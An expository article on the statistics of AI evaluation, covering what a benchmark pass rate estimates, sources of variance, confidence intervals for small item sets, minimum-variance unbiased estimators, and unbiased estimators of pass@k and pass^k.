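# Estimating a Deployed Model's Success Rate from a Finite Sample of Evaluation Items

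## What does a pass rate on sampled items estimate?

In an AI evaluation, an evaluator gives a model a set of tasks, grades the answers and reports the share the model got right. For large language models, the tasks usually come from a benchmark, a collection such as SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks each involve repairing an open-source Python project. Running one such task can take significant time and money, so evaluators often run only part of a benchmark. They then need statistical estimation to work out how much they can infer from the resulting percentage about the tasks left out, similar tasks or the model's success in actual use. Much of the theory comes from survey sampling, the branch of statistics that uses part of a population to describe the whole.

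An item is one test task, scored pass or fail. The item bank is the full collection of $N$ items, and the evaluator runs a sample of $n$ of them. The pass rate is the fraction of sampled items that the model passes. A language model's output is normally partly random, so the model may pass an item on one attempt and fail it on the next. Item $i$ therefore has a probability $p_i$ of being passed on any one attempt, and the recorded pass or fail is the result of a single attempt.

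The chance $p_i$ depends on the model, its settings and the scaffold (the software that gives the model its tools and turns its output into actions), so a pass rate is an estimate for one particular combination of the three. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) found that agent leaderboards rank fixed pairs of model and scaffold very consistently, with a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect. They rank the underlying models much less consistently, with a reliability of 0.15 to 0.84.

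### Three possible targets

Bank accuracy is the model's true average success over all the items in the bank:

$$\theta_{\text{bank}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i .$$

Generalized accuracy is the average success over the wider population of tasks that the bank stands for. If $X$ is a random task from that population, then $\theta_{\text{gen}} = E[p(X)]$. The deployment success rate weights each task $t$ by its share $w_t$ of what users actually bring to the model:

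$$\theta_{\text{dep}} = \sum_t w_t\, p_t, \qquad \sum_t w_t = 1 .$$

A hypothetical bank of ten coding items contains six short repairs and four long ones. The model passes any short repair with probability 0.9 and any long one with probability 0.4. The items came from a population in which the two kinds are equally common, but by chance the bank has one short repair too many. The company that deploys the model mostly needs long repairs.

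| Target | Short repairs | Long repairs | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank accuracy | 60% | 40% | 0.70 |
| Generalized accuracy | 50% | 50% | 0.65 |
| Deployment success rate | 20% | 80% | 0.50 |

An evaluator who runs five of the ten items and sees four passes will report 80%. That is 10 points above the success rate for the bank, 15 above the rate for the population and 30 above the rate for the company.

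The last of these gaps is the hardest to close. If only the mix of tasks differs, as here, reweighting the items corrects for it, provided each task type's share of actual use is known. But the tasks in use may be unlike any in the bank. Hardy and colleagues work out how well a ranking would hold up on new tasks built in the same way as the old ones, but they warn that this kind of generalization does not establish that a benchmark represents all real-world uses. Researchers at Princeton University evaluated 14 frontier models in more than 500 benchmark runs. They reported that their findings, which they called preliminary, agreed with field reports of a gap between agents' performance on benchmarks and in deployment.

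### Bias, variance and mean squared error

Write $\hat\theta$ for the estimate and $\theta$ for the target. Imagine repeating the whole procedure many times, and let $E$ stand for the average over those repetitions. Then

$$\text{bias} = E[\hat\theta]-\theta, \qquad \text{variance} = E\big[(\hat\theta-E[\hat\theta])^2\big],$$

$$\text{mean squared error} = E\big[(\hat\theta-\theta)^2\big] = \text{variance} + \text{bias}^2 .$$

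An estimator is unbiased if its bias is zero whatever the true value is. When the evaluator draws items from the bank with equal chances, the pass rate is unbiased for bank accuracy, because over many repetitions every item turns up equally often. Unequal chances can bias it. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, simulated 40-task samples from SWE-bench Verified and compared each sample's score with the score on all 500 tasks. Drawing tasks directly at random gave a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 7.1 percentage points. Picking code repositories first, with equal chances, and then tasks within them gave an average score 3 to 4 points below the score on all 500 tasks.

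If the evaluator runs every item in the ten-item example once, only the model's answers vary at random. The variance of the pass rate is $(6\times0.9\times0.1 + 4\times0.4\times0.6)/10^2 = 0.015$, a standard deviation of about 12 points. This is also the mean squared error of the pass rate as an estimate of bank accuracy. As an estimate of the deployment success rate, the pass rate has a bias of 0.20, which adds $0.20^2 = 0.04$ and brings the mean squared error to 0.055. Ten attempts per item would reduce the variance to 0.0015, but the mean squared error for deployment would still be 0.0415, so the root mean squared error would fall only from 23 points to 20.

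For generalized accuracy, the same discrepancy can count as bias or as variance. If every repetition samples from the same bank, that bank's surplus of short repairs is a bias of 5 points. If each repetition instead starts with a fresh bank from the same population, some banks are too easy and others too hard, but they average 0.65, so the 5 points are part of the variance. An evaluator has to decide which kind of repetition the error bar refers to.

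### Variance from the items and variance from the attempts

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, takes the view with fresh banks. He supposes that the questions in a benchmark are random draws from a hypothetical, infinite and unseen "super-population", which lets an analyst study the underlying skill and leave the particular questions behind. The score on an item then varies for two reasons: some items are harder than others, and the model's answers to any one item vary. With $n$ independently drawn items and $K$ attempts at each,

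$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(p)}{n} + \frac{E[p(1-p)]}{nK}.$$

The first term comes from which items the evaluator drew, and the second comes from the model's own randomness. More attempts per item shrink only the second term, so an evaluator with a fixed total of $nK$ attempts does best to use them on new items for as long as there are any.

Miller works through a case in which each item's success probability $p$ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Then $\operatorname{Var}(p)=1/12$ and $E[p(1-p)]=1/6$, so randomness in the model's answers accounts for two thirds of the variance at one attempt per item. Two attempts per item cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds. With 100 items, the standard deviation is 5 points at one attempt per item and can fall no lower than 2.9 points with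 more attempts.

Miller advises against lowering the model's sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, to get rid of the second term. In his true-or-false example with the same even spread, temperature zero turns every chance above one half into a certain pass and every chance below it into a certain fail, which triples the item variance to 1/4. If the chances are instead spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the average also rises from 2/3 to 3/4, so the evaluator has measured a different quantity.

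On the fixed-bank view, the item term arises only because the evaluator ran part of the bank. It shrinks as the sample takes in more of the bank (by the finite-bank correction) and disappears when she has run all $N$ items, which leaves only the randomness of the answers. This view assumes very little, because the evaluator makes the random draw herself and knows it was random, whereas nobody drew a benchmark's questions at random from a population of questions. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, describe the task distribution behind a benchmark as only implicitly defined, through the curators' choice of questions. An interval for generalized accuracy is therefore only as reliable as the assumption that those choices behave like random draws.

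By contrast, Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, accepts the fixed set as a target only where the set itself matters, as with a driving test whose questions are public or a list of important open problems. That seems too strict, because someone who runs 40 tasks out of 500 to save money wants the score on all 500, which is the target Qiu sets. But most readers of a published score take it as evidence about more than those 500 tasks, and for those readers, Wang is right that the item term must be kept.

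*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as report AI 800-3 in February 2026, formalizes this distinction. It separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions (bank accuracy in the terms used here), from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the population of questions behind the benchmark, and tests methods for estimating both on 22 frontier models and three benchmarks. NIST's summary, *New Report*, compares the resulting intervals on GPQA-Diamond, a set of biology, chemistry and physics questions. The methods give nearly the same point estimates but intervals of different widths. The usual standard error, the standard deviation of the item scores divided by $\sqrt n$, gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy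 but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

For the ten-item bank, the usual method gives too large a standard error (the estimated standard deviation of the pass rate) because it counts differences in difficulty between items as noise, even though the evaluator has run every item. It gives about 15 points with one attempt per item, where the true figure is 12, and about 9 with ten attempts per item, where the true figure is 4. Calculating the narrower interval requires repeated attempts, because with only one attempt per item the evaluator can't distinguish a hard item from an unlucky answer.

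For generalized accuracy, Keller and colleagues got the narrowest intervals from generalized linear mixed models, which are regressions that treat each item's difficulty as random and estimate how widely it varies. These regressions require more assumptions about the benchmark. They also separate the variance between questions from the variance between attempts at the same question. A set of language models averaged roughly 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading simple tables and one about spotting invalid arguments. Compared with the argument task, the table task had more variance between questions and less between attempts, so extra attempts at each question would improve precision more on the argument task.

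Wang measured the variance from items and the variance from answers across many benchmarks, mostly for the difference in score between two models that answer the same items. Much of the item variance cancels in this difference because similar models tend to do poorly on the same items. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from items was typically less than half the standard error from answers. For two training runs of a coding model on SWE-bench Verified, the ratio was about a sixth.

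Those ratios overstate how much averaging over many attempts helps a single score, because the variance between items does not cancel as it does in a paired comparison. Wang's figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, include an unpaired comparison, where averaging lowers the standard error of the difference from about 6 points to 4 for models that pass half the problems. Wang also found that success chances across items fit a Beta distribution with parameters $p$ and $1-p$, where $p$ is the model's average. The variance of that distribution is $p(1-p)/2$, half the total of $p(1-p)$, so items and answers contribute equally to the variance of a single score, and averaging can cut its standard error by at most about 29%. The split can change with temperature, though. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, answers contributed most of the variance at a temperature of 0.8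 and items contributed most at 0.2, with the total about the same.

All of this assumes that the items are independent draws. On DROP, where many questions share one passage, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points when he accounted for the shared passages and 0.44 points when he did not. Qiu found the same effect on school mathematics problems generated from templates. The score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten.

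### Why normal-approximation intervals fail on small item sets

The textbook 95% interval for a pass rate $\hat\theta$ is

$$\hat\theta \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta)/n}.$$

The normal-approximation interval relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results are nearly normally distributed. Miller recommends it, and there is little reason to object for benchmarks with thousands of items. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, object to using it with fewer than a few hundred. They simulated 80,000 evaluations of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items, with true success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. At 100 items, the nominal 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time, so it missed 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. That is tolerable for some purposes, but coverage gets worse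 with fewer items.

This happens because the formula estimates the noise from the observed pass rate. If a model passes 20 items out of 20, the estimated noise is zero and the interval shrinks to the single point 100%. A model whose true rate is 95% will pass all 20 items 36% of the time ($0.95^{20}$), so for that model the interval can contain the true rate at most 64% of the time. At 17, 18 or 19 passes, the upper end of the interval is above 100%.

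Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of two replacements. The Wilson interval contains every rate $\theta$ within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error computed from $\theta$ itself: $|\hat\theta-\theta| \le 1.96\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)/n}$. For 20 passes out of 20, it runs from 83.9% to 100%. The Bayesian alternative first assumes that all rates are equally likely, then updates to a Beta distribution with parameters one plus the number of passes and one plus the number of failures. For the same data, it gives an interval of 83.9% to 99.9%. The Clopper–Pearson interval, known as the exact interval, contains the true rate at least as often as its stated confidence level, but it is usually wider than necessary.

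Both replacements count each item once and treat the items as independent draws from a population, so they give intervals for generalized accuracy. An evaluator who makes ten attempts at each of 20 items and enters the results as 200 separate items will get an interval that is too narrow, because she still has only 20 items.

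## Is the plain pass rate already the best unbiased estimator?

Many estimators are unbiased. An evaluator who runs 20 items could report the pass rate on all 20, the pass rate on the even-numbered ones, or 100% if the model passes the first item and 0% if it fails. If she draws the items at random with equal probability, all three estimators average to the true value and differ only in variance. A minimum-variance unbiased estimator has the smallest variance of any unbiased estimator, whatever the true value is. Whether the pass rate qualifies depends on whether the evaluator knows anything about the items besides the results.

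### The Rao-Blackwell theorem

Suppose the model makes $n$ independent attempts and passes each with probability $\theta$. These can be single attempts at $n$ items drawn independently from a large population, in which case $\theta$ is generalized accuracy, or $n$ attempts at one item. Let $z_i$ be 1 if attempt $i$ passes and 0 if it fails, and let $c$ be the total number of passes.

A statistic is any quantity computed from the data. It is sufficient for $\theta$ if, once its value is known, the distribution of the data does not depend on $\theta$. Here $c$ is sufficient because every sequence with $c$ passes has the same probability, $\theta^c(1-\theta)^{n-c}$. Given $c$, all such sequences are equally likely whatever the value of $\theta$, so knowing the order of the passes gives no further information about $\theta$.

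C. R. Rao in 1945 and David Blackwell in 1947 independently showed how to use a sufficient statistic to improve an estimator. In the form given by Paxton (2026), in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*, the theorem starts from any unbiased estimator $S$ and a sufficient statistic $T$, and replaces $S$ by its average given $T$:

$$S^* = E[S \mid T].$$

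Because $T$ is sufficient, this average does not involve the unknown $\theta$, so the evaluator can calculate it. It is still unbiased, since $E[S^*] = E\big[E[S\mid T]\big] = E[S] = \theta$. The law of total variance splits the variance of $S$ into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(S) = \operatorname{Var}\big(E[S\mid T]\big) + E\big[\operatorname{Var}(S\mid T)\big] = \operatorname{Var}(S^*) + E\big[\operatorname{Var}(S\mid T)\big].$$

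The last term is an average of variances and can't be negative, so $\operatorname{Var}(S^*) \le \operatorname{Var}(S)$. The two variances are equal only if $S$ is already a function of $T$.

Take the crudest rule above, $S = z_1$, which uses only the first item. If the model passed $c$ of the $n$ items and every order is equally likely, the chance that the first item was one of the passes is

$$E[z_1 \mid c] = \binom{n-1}{c-1}\bigg/\binom{n}{c} = \frac{c}{n}.$$

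The result, $c/n$, is the plain pass rate. The variance falls from $\theta(1-\theta)$ to $\theta(1-\theta)/n$. With 20 items and $\theta = 0.7$, the variance falls from 0.21 to 0.0105, and the standard deviation falls from 46 percentage points to 10. Starting from the even-numbered items gives the same result, because each of them also has a $c/n$ chance of being a pass.

### The Lehmann-Scheffé theorem

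This shows only that the pass rate has lower variance than some cruder estimators. A different starting estimator might lead to another function of $c$ with even smaller variance. To rule that out, we need to show that the sufficient statistic is also complete, which means that the only function of it with mean zero for every $\theta$ is the function that is zero everywhere.

The number of passes is complete. Suppose that some function $h(c)$ averages zero for every $\theta$ between 0 and 1:

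$$\sum_{c=0}^{n} h(c)\binom{n}{c}\theta^c(1-\theta)^{n-c} = 0 .$$

Dividing by $(1-\theta)^n$ and writing $\rho = \theta/(1-\theta)$ turns the left side into a polynomial in $\rho$ with coefficients $h(c)\binom{n}{c}$. A polynomial that is zero for every positive $\rho$ has only zero coefficients, so $h(c)=0$ for every $c$.

By the Lehmann-Scheffé theorem, an unbiased estimator that depends on the data only through a complete sufficient statistic is the unique minimum-variance unbiased estimator. To prove this for the pass rate $c/n$, let $U$ be any unbiased estimator. Averaging $U$ given $c$ produces an estimator $U^*$ that is also unbiased and has no more variance than $U$. The difference $U^* - c/n$ is a function of $c$ that averages zero for every $\theta$, so by completeness it is zero. $U^*$ is therefore the pass rate, and $U$ cannot have a smaller variance.

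Random's *Best Unbiased Estimators*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, proves the same result with the Cramér-Rao bound, a lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimator. For $n$ independent pass-or-fail trials, this bound is $\theta(1-\theta)/n$, which is exactly the variance of the pass rate. Both proofs assume $n$ is fixed in advance, since a rule that stops testing early can change which estimator is best.

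Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction*, apply this result to language models. They train a verifier, a model that predicts how likely a partial mathematical solution is to end in the right answer. For training data, they have a language model complete each partial solution several times and count the correct endings. They prove that the share of correct endings is the minimum-variance unbiased estimator and conclude that only additional information can reduce the variance. They get this information from a second set of completions, already generated, that starts one reasoning step later. In a simulation that assumed a normal distribution for the later success rates, combining the two sets made eight completions about as precise as ten.

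### Drawing from a finite bank

An evaluator who samples from a bank normally runs each item at most once, so her draws are not independent: each passing item she draws leaves one fewer among the rest. Suppose for now that the model's result on each item never varies, and that it would pass $M$ of the $N$ items, so that bank accuracy is $\theta = M/N$. The number of passes in a random sample of $n$ then has a hypergeometric distribution:

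$$P(c) = \binom{M}{c}\binom{N-M}{n-c}\bigg/\binom{N}{n}.$$

If the evaluator records only passes and fails, and not which items produced them, every order is again equally likely for a given $c$, so $c$ is sufficient. To see that it is also complete, suppose $h(c)$ averages zero for every $M$. When $M=0$, the only possible count is $c=0$, so $h(0)=0$. When $M=1$, the count is 0 or 1, and since $h(0)=0$, $h(1)=0$ too. Continuing up to $M=n$ shows that every value of $h$ is zero. With only these records, the pass rate is therefore also the minimum-variance unbiased estimator of bank accuracy. Särndal (1976), in *On Uniformly Minimum Variance Estimation in Finite Populations*, describes two older proofs of this and shows that they agree in a more general setting.

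The result still holds if the model's answers are partly random. The estimator must be unbiased for every possible model, including those whose results never vary, and those models alone force $h$ to be zero.

The variance is smaller than for independent draws. Let $\sigma^2=\theta(1-\theta)$ be the variance of a single draw and $\kappa$ the covariance between any two draws. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(c) = n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\kappa .$$

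If the evaluator runs the whole bank, she always counts exactly $M$ passes, so the variance must be zero at $n=N$. That gives $\kappa = -\sigma^2/(N-1)$. Putting this back in and dividing by $n^2$ gives

$$\operatorname{Var}\!\left(\frac{c}{n}\right) = \frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{n}\cdot\frac{N-n}{N-1}.$$

The second factor is the finite-bank correction. Suppose a model passes 70 of 100 items drawn from a bank of 1,000. Without the correction, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.7\times0.3/100}$, or 4.58 points. The correction multiplies the variance by $900/999$, which lowers the standard error to 4.35 points. If the bank had only 200 items, the same sample would cover half of it, and the standard error would be 3.25 points. If the bank had a million items, the correction would be negligible. The number of items run matters much more than the size of the bank unless the sample is a sizeable share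 of the bank.

The correction does not apply to generalized accuracy, so that standard error stays at 4.58 points. It also does not shrink the variance that comes from the model's answers. If items and answers contribute equally to the variance, as Wang found, the standard error for bank accuracy in this example is about 4.5 points.

### What item labels change

An evaluator usually does know which items she ran. A benchmark item has an identifier and a text, and often a record of how earlier models did on it. Suppose that before drawing the sample she writes down a guess $a_j$ for the model's result on each item $j$ in the bank. She can then use

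$$\hat\theta_a = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} a_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in s}(z_i - a_i),$$

where $s$ is the set of sampled items. The first term is the score that the guesses predict for the bank. The second is the average error of the guesses on the items she ran, and it corrects the prediction.

This estimator is unbiased however bad the guesses are. Over repeated random samples, the second term averages to the bank mean of $z$ minus the bank mean of $a$, so the guesses cancel. They do affect the variance, which now depends on how much the errors $z_j-a_j$ vary across the bank. For a bank of 1,000 items of which the model would pass 700, and a sample of 100, the standard errors are:

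| Guesses | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Right on every item | 0 |
| Right on 90%, with errors equally split between passes and fails | 3.0 points |
| The same for every item (the plain pass rate) | 4.35 points |
| Coin tosses | 6.4 points |
| Wrong on every item | 8.7 points |

$\hat\theta_a$ has lower variance than the pass rate when the guesses $a$ are good and higher variance when they are bad, so neither estimator is best for every bank. No other unbiased estimator is either. A uniformly best one would need zero variance on the bank where the guesses are exactly right, because $\hat\theta_a$ has zero variance there. Any list of passes and fails could serve as the guesses, so it would need zero variance on every possible bank. It would then have to give the exact bank accuracy from any sample, which is impossible unless the evaluator runs every item.

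This does not contradict the Lehmann-Scheffé theorem, because the labelled data are not complete. The difference between $\hat\theta_a$ and the pass rate is the bank mean of the guesses minus their sample mean, which averages zero for every possible bank but is not always zero. Also, $c$ is no longer sufficient, because *which* items the model passed is now part of the evidence.

Godambe (1955), in *A Unified Theory of Sampling From Finite Populations*, was the first to prove a result of this kind. Aronow and Lopatto (2026), in *Minimax unbiased estimation for finite populations with bounded outcomes*, summarize it as saying that, for a broad class of sampling designs (random rules for picking the sample), no unbiased linear estimator has the smallest variance for every population if the outcomes can take any values. The review of *On UMV-estimators in survey sampling* (1973) notes an exception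 for "unicluster" designs, in which two different samples never share an item. An example is cutting the bank into ten fixed batches and running one at random. Only one weighted sum of the results is then unbiased, so no other unbiased weighted sum can have a smaller variance. The argument from guesses has no such exception, because $\hat\theta_a$ also includes a constant, the mean of the guesses. It also works when the only possible outcomes are pass and fail.

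Debabrata Basu, who took up these questions in *An Essay on the Logical Foundations of Survey Sampling, Part One* (1971, reprinted 2011), thought that labels need not cause trouble. His reply to Godambe, reprinted in *Selected Works of Debabrata Basu* (DasGupta, 2011), uses the example of a class of 100 students, some of whom have seen the musical *Hair*. If a surveyor asks 20 of them at random and records only the answers, the likelihood (the probability of the data as a function of the unknowns) depends only on how many students in the class have seen the show. If the surveyor also records names, the likelihood depends on all 100 individual answers. Basu advised leaving the names out if they can't be related to the answers, just as nobody records the time of day at which a coin was tossed.

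The plain pass rate is the best unbiased estimator only for an evaluator who has no information that distinguishes the items, or who chooses not to use it. Evaluators working with a benchmark usually have such information. They can see that some items are longer than others, and an earlier version of the model will probably have passed many of the same ones. An evaluator who uses this information, for instance by taking another model's predictions as guesses of the result on each item, can get a more accurate estimate without introducing bias.

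Statisticians responded to Godambe's result by adopting a weaker requirement. Roy and Chakravarti (1960), in *Estimating the Mean of a Finite Population*, looked for an admissible estimator, meaning that no other estimator does at least as well on every population and better on some. Aronow and Lopatto prove that a particular estimator is admissible among unbiased ones, and this estimator is the pass rate when items are scored pass or fail and drawn with equal chances and a fixed sample size. So even with labels, no unbiased estimator improves on the pass rate for some banks without doing worse for others. This is only a weak reason to prefer the pass rate, because the same proof works for $\hat\theta_a$ with any fixed guesses strictly between 0 and 1.

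Aronow and Lopatto also look for the unbiased method with the smallest worst-case error when each outcome has known upper and lower limits. For pass-or-fail items, the solution is to set every guess to one half and run each item independently with the same probability. With 1,000 items and an expected sample of 100, the standard error is 4.743 points whatever the model's results. Running exactly 100 items and reporting the pass rate has a standard error of at most 4.746 points, which occurs when the model would pass half the bank. The error falls to 4.35 points when the model would pass 70% and to zero when it would pass everything. Few evaluators would accept a larger error in those cases to reduce the worst case by 0.003 points.

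### Is unbiasedness worth having?

All of these results compare unbiased estimators with each other. An evaluator who wants to be close to the truth may do better to accept some bias in exchange for less variance. The simplest example adds one imaginary pass and one imaginary fail to the data:

$$\tilde\theta = \frac{c+1}{n+2}.$$

The estimator $(s+1)/(n+2)$, where $s$ is the number of passes in $n$ trials, is the mean of the Beta distribution from which Bowyer and colleagues compute their Bayesian interval. For independent trials with success rate $\theta$, its variance is $n\theta(1-\theta)/(n+2)^2$ and its bias is $(1-2\theta)/(n+2)$, which pulls the estimate towards one half. With $n=20$ and $\theta=0.7$, the variance is 0.0087 and the squared bias is 0.0003, so the mean squared error is about 0.0090. The pass rate is the best unbiased estimator, but its mean squared error in this example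 is higher, at 0.0105, all of it variance.

With 20 items, the biased estimator $(c+1)/(n+2)$ has a lower mean squared error than the pass rate when the true rate is between about 14% and 86%, and the pass rate has the lower error outside that range. At a true rate of 99%, the root mean squared error is 4.9 percentage points for the biased estimator and 2.2 for the pass rate. Pulling the estimate towards one half is therefore a bad idea for a model that almost always succeeds, which is the kind many developers hope to deploy.

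The pass rate has a different problem near 100%. Suppose a model passes 300 items out of 300. The unbiased estimate of its failure rate is zero. But a model with failure rate $q$ passes 300 independent items in a row with probability $(1-q)^{300}$, and this stays above 5% until $q$ reaches

$$1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099 .$$

The upper 95% confidence bound on the failure rate is therefore about 1%. Statisticians often approximate this bound as $3/n$, because $-\ln 0.05$ is about 3. For a system that handles 10,000 tasks a day, the data are compatible with up to about 99 failures a day, provided the tasks resemble the test items. Showing with the same confidence that the failure rate is below one in 10,000 would require about 30,000 passes without a failure.

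If the 300 items came from a bank of 1,000 and the evaluator cares only about that bank, the bound is a little tighter. Assuming again that the model's results don't vary, a bank with eight failing items would produce a sample with no failures about 5.7% of the time, and a bank with nine would produce one about 4.0% of the time. So at 95% confidence, the model fails at most eight of the 1,000 items, or 0.8%.

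Unbiasedness does not reduce this uncertainty, because it concerns the average over many evaluations and the evaluator has only one. Some quantities have no unbiased estimator, such as the average number of tasks up to and including the first failure, $1/(1-\theta)$. With $n$ fixed, the average of any function of $c$ is a polynomial in $\theta$, which stays finite as $\theta$ approaches 1, while $1/(1-\theta)$ grows without limit.

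The weakness of $(c+1)/(n+2)$ is that it pulls every estimate towards one half, whether or not one half is plausible. An empirical Bayes estimator uses the data to choose a better value to pull towards. Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, tested one on accuracy by topic, where each topic may have only a handful of questions. For topic $g$, let $Z_g$ be the plain pass rate, $\hat\sigma_g^2$ its estimated variance, and $\hat f_g$ a prediction from a regression fitted to the results on all topics. The estimate is

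$$\hat\mu_g = \frac{\hat A}{\hat\sigma_g^2+\hat A}\,Z_g + \frac{\hat\sigma_g^2}{\hat\sigma_g^2+\hat A}\,\hat f_g .$$

The quantity $\hat A$ estimates how far the true accuracies lie from the regression's predictions. It is the average squared gap between $Z_g$ and $\hat f_g$, minus the part due to sampling noise, with a floor of zero. Suppose $\hat A$ is 0.01 and the regression predicts 50% for a topic on which the model passed 7 questions out of 10. The variance of the pass rate is 0.021, so the prediction gets about two thirds of the weight and the estimate is 56%. With 70 passes out of 100, the prediction would get only a sixth of the weight and the estimate would be 67%.

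Fogliato and colleagues drew 1,000 samples of questions from existing datasets in each experiment and compared the estimates with the accuracy on the full datasets. They used four small open models of the time, including Mistral-7B and Gemma-2b. On multiple-choice questions, the mean squared error of the empirical Bayes estimates was on average 30% lower than that of the plain pass rate. The intervals were 20% narrower on average, but this reduced the coverage of some of them. Most contained the true accuracy at least 90% of the time, against the nominal 95%. On the text-generation tasks from BIG-bench, where the plain pass rate was already very precise, empirical Bayes did worse, with a mean squared error of 0.0016 against 0.0010.

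These gains are averages over many topics. If the model is unusually weak on one topic and the regression predicts ordinary performance there, the estimate for that topic will be too high on average, and a safety evaluator may be looking for that very topic. Shrinkage makes sense for a table of 50 topic scores that readers will use as a whole. For a decision that depends on one topic, the plain pass rate with a proper interval is safer, because strong results on other topics don't raise it.

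Later work on language models has extended the idea with hierarchical Bayesian models, which treat the success rates of related groups as draws from a common distribution and estimate that distribution along with the rates. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) combines such a model with a clustering of the prompts by their embeddings, which are numerical representations of the text. *BayesAME* (2026) applies the Bayesian approach to bank accuracy, estimating a model's score on a full benchmark from a subset of the items when other models' scores on every item are available. It can also choose the size of the subset. The extra information comes from the item labels, which link the new model's results to those of the older ones. Unlike the plain pass rate, this method assumes that the older models' results are a good guide to where the new model will fail.

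## How is success over several attempts estimated without bias?

The pass rate measures how often a single attempt succeeds, but some uses of a model depend on several attempts at the same task. A programmer with good automatic tests can let a model write ten versions of a function and keep any version that passes, so one success is enough. A company whose agent handles refunds needs it to get the same request right every time. Evaluators have a measure for each case. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at an item succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all $k$ succeed. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, then

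$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k .$$

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) gave the estimator of pass@k that most evaluators now use. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn et al., 2024) introduced pass^k for customer-service agents in a simulated shop and airline.

The score for a set of items is the average of the items' individual scores. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns against applying the formula to the overall pass rate instead. If a model always passes half the items and never passes the rest, its pass@5 and pass^5 are both 50%. Putting the overall pass rate of 50% into the formulas would give 97% and 3%.

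### Averaging over every subset of the attempts

Suppose an evaluator has stored $n$ attempts at one item, of which $c$ passed, and wants pass@k for some $k$ no larger than $n$. She could look at the first $k$ attempts and write down 1 if any of them passed and 0 if none did. This is unbiased, but it ignores the other $n-k$ attempts. Any other $k$ attempts would have done equally well, so she can average the result over all $\binom{n}{k}$ subsets of size $k$. A subset contains no pass only if all its members come from the $n-c$ failures, and there are $\binom{n-c}{k}$ such subsets. The average is therefore

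$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}.$$

For pass^k, she counts the subsets that contain only passes:

$$\widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \binom{c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}.$$

Averaging over subsets is Rao-Blackwellisation again. If the attempts are independent, every order of passes and failures is equally likely given $c$, so the first $k$ attempts are equally likely to be any of the subsets. The average over subsets therefore equals the crude estimator's expected value given $c$. Because $c$ is complete, each formula is the unique minimum-variance unbiased estimator for that item, by the Lehmann-Scheffé theorem. The same holds for the average over a fixed set of items, each with its own unknown $p$, because the list of all their counts is also complete.

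Statisticians call an average over all subsets a U-statistic. Its variance depends on how much the subsets overlap. Two subsets that share $j$ attempts contain $2k-j$ different attempts between them, so both consist entirely of passes with probability $p^{2k-j}$. For pass^k this gives

$$\operatorname{Var} = \sum_{j=0}^{k} \frac{\binom{k}{j}\binom{n-k}{k-j}}{\binom{n}{k}}\,p^{2k-j} \;-\; p^{2k},$$

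and the variance for pass@k is the same with $1-p$ in place of $p$.

### Why the plug-in estimate is biased

It is tempting to skip the counting and put the observed pass rate $c/n$ into the formula for pass@k. With 3 passes in 10 attempts and $k=5$, the two methods give

$$1-\binom{7}{5}\bigg/\binom{10}{5} = 1-\frac{21}{252} = 0.917 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-0.7^5 = 0.832 .$$

The second number, the plug-in estimate, is too low on average. It is the chance of getting at least one pass when drawing five attempts from the stored ten *with* replacement. Five such draws contain only about 4.1 different attempts on average, so they are less likely to include a pass than five fresh attempts. Because $(1-x)^k$ is convex, its average over a noisy $x$ is larger than its value at the average $x$, which makes the estimate $1-(1-x)^k$ too low on average. For an item with a true success probability of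 0.3, pass@5 is 0.832, but the plug-in estimate from ten attempts averages 0.760.

For pass^k, the plug-in estimate is too high instead, because drawing the same pass more than once makes it more likely that all k draws pass. An agent with 7 passes in 10 attempts gets a pass^5 of 0.083 from the unbiased formula and 0.168 from the plug-in, so the plug-in makes the agent look about twice as reliable.

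Chen and colleagues objected to the plug-in mainly because its bias depends on $n$, which distorts comparisons between models given different numbers of attempts. *PythonSaga* (2024) notes that the evaluation of StarCoder, an open code model, used 200 attempts per problem for open models and 20 for models behind a paid interface. At $k=1$ this difference introduces no bias, because both estimators equal the pass rate. At $k=5$, with a success probability of 0.3, the plug-in would average 0.828 with 200 attempts and 0.796 with 20, a gap of 3 points between two identical models.

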